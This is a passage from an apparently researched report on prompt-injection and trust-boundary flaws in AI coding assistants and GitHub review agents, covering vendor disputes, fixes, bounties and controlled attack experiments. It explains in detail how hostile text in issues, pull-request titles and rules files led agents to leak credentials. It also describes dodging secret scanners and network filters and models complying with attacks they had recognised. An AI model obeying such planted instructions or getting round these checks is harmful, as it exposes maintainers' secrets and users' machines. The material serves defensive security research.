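
### The IDEsaster audit

Marzouk's work on Copilot was part of a wider audit of AI coding tools, published in December 2025 as IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs.) The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which had CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could extract data or run commands.

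Marzouk was most surprised that some attack chains worked in every AI IDE tested. Marzouk's explanation is that vendors added an assistant to an existing editor but left the editor out of their analysis of possible attacks, because its features had been there for years and they regarded them as safe. A setting that names a program to run is reasonable when only the developer can edit it, but becomes dangerous when an assistant that reads strangers' text can edit it too.

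The audit supports the view that these flaws have a shared cause and aren't just one company's mistakes. Liu and colleagues list similar flaws in Zed, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and Lee and colleagues tested eight assistants and also found the same kinds of mistake in several products. The total of 30 is less informative because it depends on whether an attack that works in five editors counts as one flaw or five, and it can't be used to rank the products.

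### An approval that survived a change

Even an approval prompt that appears at the right time can fail to protect the user if the approved settings change later. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports this problem in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP server the first time it appeared in a project, but recorded the approval under the server's name alone. Anyone who could later edit the entry could keep the name and change the command. Cursor then ran the new command without asking each time the victim opened the project, so the attacker kept access to the machine.

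According to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needed either write permission on a branch the victim was using, in a repository with a server the victim had already approved, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. A compromised colleague is more likely to have such access than an outside contributor, but an outsider's change would have had the same effect if a maintainer merged it without noticing the new command.

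Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fix, but Check Point's tests confirmed that any change to a server's entry, even one added space, now makes the prompt appear again. Tenable lists the severity as 7.2. The flaw is a "time of check to time of use" mistake, in which a program checks something once and relies on the result after the thing may have changed.

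### Does trusting a folder cover branches that arrive later?

Cursor treated the outdated approval as a flaw, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed similar reports about trusted folders without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. The security company Mindgard sent them those reports in February 2026 and describes them in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Once a user had trusted a project, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI showed no new trust prompt when the project's settings files changed, and would run whatever commands the new files contained.

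In August, Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) applied the argument to code review. In its scenario, a maintainer marks their own project as trusted in Claude Code. Months later, a stranger opens a pull request that appears to fix a known bug. The maintainer switches the folder to the stranger's branch and starts Claude Code to ask for a review. The branch contains a .mcp.json file with an ordinary-looking server name and a hostile command. Claude Code runs the command when it starts, before the maintainer has typed anything and even if they aren't signed in.

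Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". It places the security boundary at the user's decision to trust the folder, which it says covers the repository's settings and anything later checked out there, including other branches. It therefore holds that running a new branch's settings crosses no boundary, and that the trust prompt is not meant to protect users from malicious changes to a repository they have already trusted. Anthropic added that VS Code's Workspace Trust does not prompt again after a pull or a branch switch either. It also rejected the point about signing in, because Claude Code starts these servers as part of the local project, whether or not the user has an account.

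The vendors gave Mindgard further reasons. Anthropic expected users to catch malicious changes through pull requests and code review. OpenAI worried about approval fatigue, the tendency to accept prompts without reading them when there are too many, and noted that several tools might all ask about the same change. Another argument for their position, which Mindgard does not report, is that a hostile branch can also attack through build scripts and tests. A developer who switches to the branch and runs the tests may lose just as much, so a new prompt about assistant settings would close only one of several routes.

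Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic applied its own rule correctly and described VS Code accurately, but it objects to the rule itself. It argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone may ever open against it, and that users decide to trust the repository before those branches exist. Opening an unfamiliar file in an editor normally just displays it, whereas starting an assistant can execute what the branch contains. Users also have no intermediate choice, because they cannot use the assistant in a folder they decline to trust.

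Mindgard notes that the prompt does not tell users they are approving all future changes. It adds that the people who can change a project vary over time, so an approval given in January also covers changes by a contractor who joins in July. Mindgard does not consider code review a sufficient safeguard, since a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a settings file among forty changed files.

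The argument that code review is a safeguard has a more basic weakness in the Immersive Labs case. Review can keep a bad settings file out of the base branch, but here the maintainer starts the assistant to carry out the review, before the file has been checked. The maintainer could read the changed files on GitHub's website first, but only someone who already knows about the danger would have a reason to look for .mcp.json.

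Visual Studio Code's approach supports Anthropic on folders in general and Immersive Labs on the kind of file used in the demonstration. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* describes a list of trusted folders whose subfolders are also trusted, which fits Anthropic's account. But the same page tells users to trust a folder if they trust the project's authors and maintainers, which doesn't cover a stranger who opens a pull request. VS Code also offers the intermediate choice that Immersive Labs wants, a Restricted Mode in which users can read and edit files while the editor disables AI agents and limits other features that might run code. For MCP servers, Mindgard quotes a rule from VS Code's documentation that users must confirm their trust again when they add a server or change its configuration.

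#### What the prompt tells the user

The wording of a trust prompt matters a great deal if one answer covers everything a project may later contain. Adversa AI compared the trust prompts of four command-line assistants in its May report. Gemini CLI listed the project's MCP servers by name, and Cursor's assistant warned about such servers in general. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. All four preselected "yes" and started the project's servers once the user accepted.

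Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that .mcp.json could run code and let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Anthropic replaced it with a shorter, general question. Anthropic had responded to Check Point's hooks report with a more explicit warning, so the change weakened its own fix and shows how easily a redesign can undo one that consists only of wording.

Adversa AI also pointed out that the warnings were inconsistent. A project that tries to turn off permission questions triggers a separate red warning with "no" selected by default. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggered no such warning, although those servers can run any program without any action by the model. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, answering that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. Adversa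 AI argues that users do not know what they are agreeing to, though it does not dispute Anthropic's right to decide where the boundary lies. Judging by the prompt's wording, Adversa AI seems to be right about what users understand.

#### What each position costs users

Immersive Labs proposes that the harness record a hash of each settings file when the user trusts the folder. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The harness would recalculate the hashes at every start. If one differed, it would withdraw the trust, name the changed file and ask again. Mindgard would also include any scripts that the settings refer to, because otherwise an attacker could leave an approved hook alone and edit the script it runs. Its version would also show what changed and who changed it. According to Mindgard, Codex already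 calculates a similar value for its project settings but does not use it to prompt the user again.

Under Anthropic's rule, users answer only one trust question per project, so they must remember to inspect the settings files every time they switch to someone else's branch. Forgetting once can expose every credential on the machine. This mainly affects maintainers of public projects, who are most likely to open strangers' branches, and has almost no effect on developers who work alone on private code.

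The Immersive Labs proposal would interrupt users for a colleague's legitimate change as well as a hostile one. Switching between branches with different settings might also trigger the prompt, unless the harness remembered each approved version. Immersive Labs concedes that some people would approve changes without checking them, and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes. Mindgard replies that these files rarely change once a project is set up, so most users would see no prompt in an ordinary week. It gives no measurements, but Cursor and VS Code already prompt users again when a server's configuration changes, so the idea is at least workable. An occasional extra prompt seems a minor inconvenience for a maintainer who reviews strangers' code.

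Claude Code has changed since some of these reports. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for servers in .mcp.json, though some sessions skip it. This is more protection than Immersive Labs described in August, when the server started without a prompt. Anthropic also states that a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers in a folder the user has not trusted. The disputed case remains unresolved because the user trusted that folder long ago, and an approval committed to the new branch might still count.

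The release notes for the same autumn list several stricter limits on what can happen before the user trusts a folder. For example, Claude Code's /ultrareview command now checks that the user has trusted the folder before it runs Git, and an extra folder added to a session cannot register plugin sources until the user accepts a trust prompt for that folder. Neither change makes Claude Code ask for trust again after a switch to another branch.

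### What these reports can establish

A vulnerability report of this kind can prove that an attack was possible in a particular version. It does not show how many users ran that version, how many of them had secrets the attack could reach, or whether any attacker ever used it.

Severity scores don't show whether anyone has exploited these flaws. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's ratings for CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft rated its severity 7.8, but knew of no exploitation and considered exploitation less likely. Tenable also reports no exploitation of the Cursor flaw before its disclosure. These statements cover only exploitation that somebody noticed. Adversa AI warns that a command started by a settings file runs before anything unusual appears on the screen, so an attack may have happened even if the assistant's own logs show nothing unusual.

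CVE counts are no better as a measure of risk, partly because vendors help decide what receives a CVE number. Cursor's flaw involving outdated approvals received CVE-2025-54136, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed Mindgard's reports of closely related behaviour as no vulnerability. A simple count therefore makes Cursor, which fixed the problem in thirteen days, look worse than the three companies that decided not to fix it. Estimating how often attackers use these routes requires evidence from deployed systems, such as workflow logs and attacks caught in progress, like the hackerbot-claw campaign against public repositories.

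## Vulnerability reports: review agents that hold credentials

Attackers who cannot get a settings file accepted have to manipulate the model with text alone. Between April and August 2026, several researchers showed that a pull request or an issue (a bug report or request, which anyone can open on a public project) could be enough. They attacked agents that Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI provide for automated work on GitHub, and in most cases they obtained the project's credentials. Some of these agents review pull requests and others sort issues or write code, but each job starts a harness on a machine that holds secrets and gives it strangers' text to read.

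### From a stranger's text to a leaked secret

Most of the attacks follow the same four steps:

1. An outsider writes text somewhere the project leaves open to everyone, such as a pull-request title, an issue or a comment.
2. An automatic job starts and puts the text into the agent's context window.
3. The model takes the text for part of its task and uses a tool that the project permits, which returns a secret from the CI runner.
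4. The result leaves through a channel that the agent needs for its normal work, such as a review comment, the job's log or a commit.

The attacker can then often read the secret on a public web page. This is worse than the confused-deputy case described earlier, because the attacker can use a copied API key from anywhere, without the model, until the project revokes it.

Two errors make this possible. The model follows instructions in the outsider's text, and the harness, or the workflow that configures it, gives an agent that reads such text access to a secret and a way to send it out. Correcting either error would stop the attack, but only the harness can be patched reliably.

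The job must also have access to secrets. Most AI agents get this access through the pull_request_target event described earlier, but OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that they can also get it through comments and collaborators.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) described this chain on 15 April. The name plays on "command and control", the security term for the channel an attacker uses to control a hijacked machine. Here the channel is GitHub, so the attacker needs no server. Aonan Guan found the problem in an Anthropic product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test agents from Google and GitHub.

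The Anthropic product was Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests for security flaws. Its harness copied the pull request's title directly into the prompt and set no limits on the model's tools. Any command the model ran inherited all the job's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key and the repository token. In Guan's test repository, a hostile title led the model to run commands that revealed these credentials, and the harness posted them on the pull request as a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect them without leaving anything in the conversation for a maintainer to notice.

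The model wrongly treated a title as an instruction. The harness's flaw seems more serious, because a reviewer that reads code and writes comments has no obvious need to run arbitrary commands where it can access the project's keys. Anthropic changed the harness, but only to block one system tool that Guan had used. Guan objects that other commands can reach the same information and that the action should permit only the tools a review needs. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan believes the attack still works in principle but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

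Anthropic also told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and added security considerations to its documentation. In effect, this security reviewer is not safe to use on pull requests from strangers, which are the ones a project has most reason to check. Anyone who installed the action before the documentation changed had less warning of this limit.

Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues, and its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments. The researchers used a hostile title and increasingly insistent comments to get the agent to post its own API key as a public comment. SecurityWeek reports that Google responded by adding "guardrail prompts" to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. The added prompts may make the attack less likely to work, but they don't correct the harness's error, so a model that is misled anyway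 can do as much damage as before.

#### GitHub's three extra layers

GitHub Copilot Agent writes pull requests to resolve issues. The attack starts only when a person assigns a malicious issue to the agent. The researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's web page does not display, so the person who assigned it saw only a harmless request.

GitHub had also built three protections into the program that runs the agent, but the attack got past all of them. The first removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's commands, but the commands could still read the credentials from other processes on the same machine. The second scanned commits for known credential formats before publication, but it missed credentials that had been encoded. The third was a network filter that blocked connections to unapproved addresses. It had to allow connections to GitHub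 because the agent publishes its work there, so the attack sent the stolen data to GitHub in an ordinary commit. Guan recovered four credentials from that commit.

This is the most informative of the three cases because GitHub had already tried to correct the harness's error. Each protection worked as designed but covered less than the project needed.

GitHub at first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue without significant security risk and saying it could not reproduce the attack. Guan responded with evidence from the program's code that GitHub had meant to prevent the problem. GitHub then reopened the report, described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. GitHub announced no specific fix for either error in that reply.

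Guan concludes that prompt injection here "is not a bug", because an agent has to read titles and issues to do its work. Guan compares it with phishing, which persists because employees have to read outside email. The comparison fits the model's error well, but it should not excuse the harness's error, and Guan doesn't use it that way. Guan argues that a project should give an agent no more access than it would give a new employee in the same job.

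### Who may start the job

If an outsider cannot start the job, the attack stops before the model reads anything. Claude Code Action relies heavily on this protection because its default token can change a project's code and workflows. The action refuses to run for people without write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could get around this rule.

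The check made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own accounts. Anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open issues in other people's public projects, but the developers had apparently assumed that an administrator must have installed any app active in a repository. The action also checked that the user was human in the mode where a user summons Claude by name, but not in the mode where the project supplies a fixed prompt, as many automatic jobs do.

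An attacker who got this far still had to mislead the model, and RyotaK did so with an issue whose text resembled an error message from a tool. The model tried to recover from the supposed error, read the job's secrets and wrote them into the issue. An attacker could use two of those secrets to ask Anthropic's server for a token with write access to the code. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so a successful attacker could have altered the action and, through it, reached every project that used it.

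RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by requiring a human user in both modes. The fix corrected the harness's error but did not make the model harder to fool.

#### When the official example is unsafe

RyotaK's next report, on 17 January, covered workflows that deliberately let anyone start the job. In its documentation, Anthropic calls this option "a significant security risk" and advises using it only for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues. Anthropic used it in its own issue-sorting workflow and in the official example that other projects copied.

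The example's job could only read code and write to issues, which is close to what the documentation recommends, but RyotaK objects that the recommended use was itself unsafe. The job still needs an API key, which is worth stealing, and by default it published a summary of its work on a public page, where the key could leak. Permission to write to issues is also risky because it covers editing issues that other people wrote. An attacker who stole a token with this permission could change a maintainer's issue after the maintainer had asked Claude for help with it, and Claude would read the changed text as the maintainer's own.

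Anthropic made several changes to the harness over the following months. It turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore text edited after the job was triggered. It also added a check on the arguments of GitHub commands and removed secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude Code starts. RyotaK gives 1.0.94 as the fixed version of the action, so a project that stopped at 1.0.78, which fixed the settings-file flaw described earlier, needs to update again.

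RyotaK still advises against letting outsiders start these jobs, and mentions having reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Attackers had already exploited a similar mistake to attack the coding assistant Cline in February 2026.

### One tool in the sandbox, another outside it

Removing secrets from the processes that Claude Code starts prevents only those processes from accessing them. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that another tool in Claude Code Action could still access the secrets. Microsoft's researchers began investigating after they saw injection attempts in public repositories.

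In workflows that people without write access can start, Anthropic had protected the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, by having the harness run those commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed from their environment. The Read tool, which opens files, ran outside the sandbox in Claude Code's main process, which still had the API key. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file, so a tool that could read any file could also read the key.

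Microsoft tested this in a laboratory workflow. Its injected text presented the task as routine compliance work, and the model used the Read tool to obtain the key. The text had the model output the key in an altered form, which avoided two safeguards: the model might have refused to print a recognisable credential, and GitHub's scanner might have removed one from the output. An attacker could then retrieve the key through web requests, comments or a detailed log, depending on what the workflow allows. In a public project, the attacker can check this beforehand by reading the workflow file.

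The model wrongly carried out a stranger's task and failed to detect that it was giving away a credential. The harness was also at fault because it isolated one tool but not another that could reach the same secret. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks the Read tool from opening a number of sensitive system files, even if the model requests them.

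This fix closes the route Microsoft used and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But it is still a list of forbidden files, and the key stays in the process that runs the Read tool. Microsoft notes that the key would not have been present if Read had run in the same sandbox as Bash. Anthropic's response to Guan similarly blocked one tool but left the secret where another tool could read it. Microsoft's first recommendation is the Agents Rule of Two, which would keep any single workflow from combining untrusted text, secrets and outside communication.

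Microsoft's test workflow used the option that Anthropic's documentation calls risky. That doesn't weaken the finding much, because the option also turns on the protection for Bash, so Microsoft was testing the set-up that Anthropic had protected most carefully.

The researchers found the flaw with help from an AI model. They first had the model probe the running system for an hour without access to its code, which produced nothing useful. They then gave it the action's code and an obfuscated copy of the underlying software. People directed the model's work and tested its ideas, and this led to the attack. Hiding a harness's code probably gives its users little protection now.

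### The Novee findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, builds AI agents that test other systems for weaknesses. Meged used the same techniques on the vendors' own repositories and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), the vendors had fixed the flaws before Novee published its accompanying report, *If You Run These Automations, You're Exposed Too*.

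In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the real flaws were in the harness, where one part relied on decisions about trust that another part had made. For instance, a command that only reads a file is harmless while its output stays private, but not when a later step publishes that output.

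#### Three rounds with Anthropic

Claude Code Action approves certain commands in advance. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the Black Hat talk, describes three attacks on these approvals over about three months. The second and third each came after Anthropic had fixed the previous one.

The action at first allowed some Git commands after 23 checks for hidden shell instructions. One allowed command had an option that names another program to run. The checks looked for suspicious characters and found none, so Git ran the program. This let Meged run code on the runner and take every secret in the workflow. In response, Anthropic removed most of the shell access.

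Claude Code also had a list of more than 40 commands that it ran without asking because they only read data. Only those on a second, shorter list were confined to the project's folder, so the rest could read any file on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested if someone showed a way to steal data. Meged then showed one, using an optional feature that copied the results of tool calls into the job's public summary. Anthropic fixed the leak through the summary, but the commands could still read the files.

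Meged could then read secrets but had no obvious way to get them out. The remaining route was Claude Code's web tool, which fetched pages from about 98 approved sites without asking permission, so that agents could look up documentation. One of those sites publishes usage figures that change with each request, so the agent could make requests in a pattern that revealed the secret through those figures. Anthropic fixed this as well. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the company eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. The number appears to refer to this last attack, since Mynavi News describes the flaw as hard to exploit because the attacker must also misuse an outside service.

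All three fixes changed the harness, and none made the model better at ignoring the issue's text. Meged does not think Anthropic's work was careless. Each patch closed its hole, but Meged could also see from it where to look next. The second round supports a more specific criticism, that Anthropic treated unrestricted file reading as acceptable as long as no data could leave, so the secret was safe only if somebody had found every possible way out.

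Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, stresses that Meged attacked default configurations, so the vendors could not blame their users. This needs some qualification for Anthropic's action, which by default ignores people without write access. RyotaK had found an issue-sorting workflow in the same repository with that rule switched off. Where a project keeps the rule, an outsider would normally need someone with write access to invoke Claude on the hostile issue.

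#### Google: a secret in the parent process

Google's Gemini CLI repository used an agent to sort new issues, which any GitHub user could open. The agent approved all its own tool calls, subject to an allowlist. Help Net Security reports that Meged used the configuration Google recommends for jobs that read untrusted text, so this deployment followed the documentation.

The harness had two flaws. It checked the allowlist when it registered the permitted tools but did not enforce it when a command ran. It also ran the agent's commands in a child process without the secrets, but the parent process kept the secrets where the child could read them. The second flaw is nearly the same as the one Guan found in GitHub Copilot Agent. An attacker with the stolen credentials could have changed Gemini CLI's own code and so reached the organisations that install it.

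Google changed the trust rules that Gemini CLI applies when it runs unattended, even though this could break existing workflows. This fix changed the harness, whereas the change that followed Guan's report added text to the prompt.

#### OpenAI: instructions for the next agent

The attack on OpenAI's Codex passed from one agent to another. OpenAI had divided its workflow for finding duplicate issues into three steps to limit the danger. First, a run of Codex without any tools read a stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary program then checked the classification, and a second run of Codex, which held a GitHub token, applied the label.

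Both runs used the same copy of the repository. The hostile issue led the agent without the token to write an AGENTS.md file there. The program in between checked only the classification, so it did not detect the file. The agent with the token then loaded the file as project instructions. Its model's mistake was more excusable than the others, because the harness had presented the file as legitimate guidance. Codex's sandbox already protected some sensitive files from changes, but not AGENTS.md.

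OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. These changes were all to the harness and the workflow. Underhill adds that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input, but warns that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. Each project has to redesign its own workflow.

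### Scores, bounties and missing advisories

The table lists severity on the usual scale from 0 to 10 and the payments that the researchers reported.

| Case | Severity | Bounty | Public identifier | Error that the fix addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | 9.4 | $100 | None | Harness, by blocking one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | None given | $1,337 | None | Model, through added prompt text |
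| GitHub Copilot Agent (Guan) | None given | $500 | None | Neither, in GitHub's reply |
| Claude Code Action, start of jobs (RyotaK) | 7.8 | $4,800 | None given | Harness and example workflow |
| Claude Code Action, Read tool (Microsoft) | None given | None given | None given | Harness |
| Claude Code, three attacks (Meged) | None given | Paid in each round, amounts not given | CVE-2026-54316 for one of them | Harness |
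| Gemini CLI (Meged) | 10.0 | None given | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | Harness |
| Codex (Meged) | None given | None given | None given | Harness and workflow |

The scores and payments are not a good guide to the danger. Anthropic scored Guan's report 9.4 and paid $100 for it, but scored RyotaK's 7.8 and paid $4,800 for it, which described a way to reach every project that used the action. The scores may not be comparable, because the scale has several versions. Guan, RyotaK and Microsoft each show that their attacks can work but don't say how often, which a project would want to know when deciding how urgently to act.

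When Lyons (2026) reported on Comment and Control in April, in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three vendors had published an advisory or requested a CVE number for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* made the same complaint. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version because they had pinned it. A workflow that pins an action names one exact version of it, which protects the project if someone later publishes a malicious update. But the project also doesn't get a fix until a maintainer changes the version, and maintainers often rely on automatic warnings drawn from public advisories.

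Vendors had good reason to publish advisories even though no version of these agents makes the model safe against prompt injection. An advisory normally tells users which version is safe, but it could also have told projects to remove secrets from the affected jobs or to limit the agent's tools. Anthropic had also released a change that users needed to install.

Anthropic and Google responded more openly to Meged's reports. Anthropic issued a CVE number, and Google published an advisory. Meged still sees a problem with paying for one bypass at a time, because each payment makes the matter look closed while the underlying exposure remains. Meged prefers Google's advisory, which described the change as an update to the trust model and so told users that more than one bug was involved. Many users will have to act on the advisory themselves, since SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious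 GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

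## Controlled experiments on planted instructions

Researchers measure how often an assistant obeys hostile instructions in the files it loads by planting such instructions in test projects, giving the assistant an ordinary programming task and recording what it does. A vulnerability report doesn't show this rate, because it needs only one successful attack. The attack success rates in these experiments range from under 20% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from the design of the tests.

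### The Rules File Backdoor

The security company Pillar Security published an early demonstration in March 2025. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) planted instructions in a Cursor rules file using characters that a model can read but a screen does not display. The file looked like harmless advice to a person reading it. Karliner then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page contained a script from an outside site, which stood in for an attacker's site, and Cursor's reply did not mention the script. Karliner demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

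GitHub's pull-request pages did not display the hidden characters either, so a maintainer could have read the file carefully and still merged it. Once merged, the file would have affected every teammate's sessions, and probably copies of the project too.

Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk, and maintained this position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub also said that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May 2025, however, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains this kind of hidden text. The warning was more useful than either reply, because people cannot review text they cannot see, and a program can reliably detect the hidden characters. It does not address visible hostile instructions, which most of the later experiments used.

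Karliner gives no success rate, but the Embrace The Red tests mentioned earlier suggest that invisible instructions are less reliable than visible ones.

### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025) reported the first large measurement, made with a test system called AIShellJack. AIShellJack contains 314 payloads, each describing a different hostile action on a Linux computer. Together they cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers took the actions from a library of tests for security software and reworded any description that sounded openly malicious.

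They planted each description in rules files from a popular public collection. They used five such files and paired each with a public codebase of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. Then they asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules file, that is, to restructure it without changing what it does. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Both editors could run any command without asking. They ran each test once, for a total of 2,826 runs, with a limit of three minutes per run.

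Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model automatically, had success rates between 66.9% and 84.1% across the five codebases. The researchers compared the other combinations on one of these codebases, a TypeScript project.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the paper's text, 73.9% in its breakdown of outcomes |
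| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

#### What counted as a success

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a command that matched the planted action, even if it never completed the action. The program that checked for matches had a low threshold. It accepted a command if a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if a single part other than routine set-up matched. The researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the program had identified attacks correctly in 99.1% of them. Of the successful attacks, 89.6% had carried out the whole action. If that 89.6% held for every combination, the attack success rate would fall from 83.4% to about 75% for Cursor and from 41.1% to about 37% for Copilot.

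The overall rates also combine actions of very different seriousness. In Cursor's Auto mode, attacks that gathered information about the computer succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those that sought credentials and 55.6% for those that sent data out. Assistants often gather such information in their normal work, so they have less reason to refuse. The researchers report no runs with clean rules files, so the rates may include matching commands that the assistants would have run anyway, though the researchers' hand check makes a large error of this kind unlikely.

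#### The attacker's wording and the user's

In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the researchers varied the user's request and the planted text separately. The attack succeeded with 15 to 19 of the payloads across five versions of the request, including one for a different task, but with 0 to 19 across five ways of presenting the planted text. A cautiously phrased request therefore offers little protection, and a low success rate for one version of an attack does little to predict the rate for another.

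In the attacks that failed, the assistant mostly ran either no commands or only ordinary ones. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ran only ordinary commands in 44.9% of its runs. Liu and colleagues had no access to the assistants' reasoning, so they usually could not tell whether a model had recognised the attack or overlooked the instruction. The distinction matters because an attacker can fix an overlooked instruction by making it more prominent.

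The researchers also tested whether blocking direct terminal access would help. They changed the planted text so that the harmful action would go into the project's source code, and 277 of 314 runs (88.2%) produced code that contained it. A developer who approves every terminal command could still run that code later as part of normal work. The test did not measure how many developers would notice the harmful code before running it.

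### Steering an assistant to a malicious package

An attacker doesn't need the assistant to run a suspicious command if it will write the attacker's code into the project. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, studied what happens when a shared instruction file directs an assistant to replace a well-known package with one that the attacker controls. (The name is a little misleading, because "hallucination" normally means that a model invents something, and here it follows an instruction.)

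Their October 2026 study covered eight harnesses and 13 models, with confirmation questions turned off. For safety, the researchers built substitutes for ten real packages, made them do nothing but print a message, and kept them on a private registry. An attack succeeded at the code level if the assistant wrote a program that imported the substitute, and succeeded fully if the program also ran and used it. For the first measure, the researchers counted only tasks in which the assistant chose the correct package when the instruction file was clean. For the second, they also required the clean program to run. AIShellJack did not include a comparison with clean instruction files.

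This study used an adaptive attacker, a program that rewrote the planted text over 20 rounds, tried the versions on a local assistant and kept the most successful. Given the resulting text, five open models in the OpenHands harness imported the substitute in 79.3% of cases and used it in 67.7%.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with five others. They describe their result as more than five times better than a method with fixed text, which averaged 15.0% on the first measure. That comparison is too generous, because the best of the five, which also refines its text automatically, averaged about 45% on the same tasks. The new method's 79% is less than double that. Both methods that refine their text still did much better than the one with fixed text.

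#### Products and newer models

The researchers also tested text they had developed against one open model in OpenHands, unchanged, on other assistants. Averaged over five packages, Cursor imported the substitute in 84% of cases in Auto mode and 88% with Composer 2.5, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 83%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, at 44%. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack without access to the victim's assistant.

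Within OpenHands, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the substitute in 23% to 50% of cases, depending on the package, compared with 95% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 39% for NumPy, a package for numerical work, to 98% for pandas, which handles tables of data. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instruction files more faithfully, which is plausible.

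The NumPy figures need some caution. For one combination of harness and model, the paper gives a success rate of 81.8% in two places and 24.7% in a third, without explanation. The other four packages have no such discrepancy with the same harness and model.

#### What Claude Code did with the instruction

The researchers read Claude Code's complete records of 87 NumPy tasks, including the model's reasoning. The attack succeeded in 27 of them (31%). In 22 of these, Claude Code cited the planted instruction as a project policy, and in two it complied without comment. In the other three, it identified the instruction as an attack and complied anyway. In one of these three, the model decided in its reasoning to tell the user about the conflict, but its message recommended installing the malicious package.

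Claude Code refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and silently used the real NumPy in 11. In the remaining 33, it first used the substitute, then went back to the real package when the program failed because the substitute wasn't installed. The assistant therefore followed the planted instruction at first in 60 of 87 tasks, or 69%. The 31% rate is partly due to the missing package, so the rest of the tasks should not all be counted as resistance by the model.

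#### Larger projects

Most of the tasks asked for a single new file. When Wang and colleagues tried the attack on changes to real open-source projects, the success rate fell to 18.6% (8 of 43 tasks). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. They attribute the drop to the larger amount of surrounding code, which makes the planted text a smaller share of the model's input. That share was already only 1.0% in one of their simpler set-ups. Their explanation might also apply to reviews of large pull requests, but they did not test reviews.

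#### Five detectors

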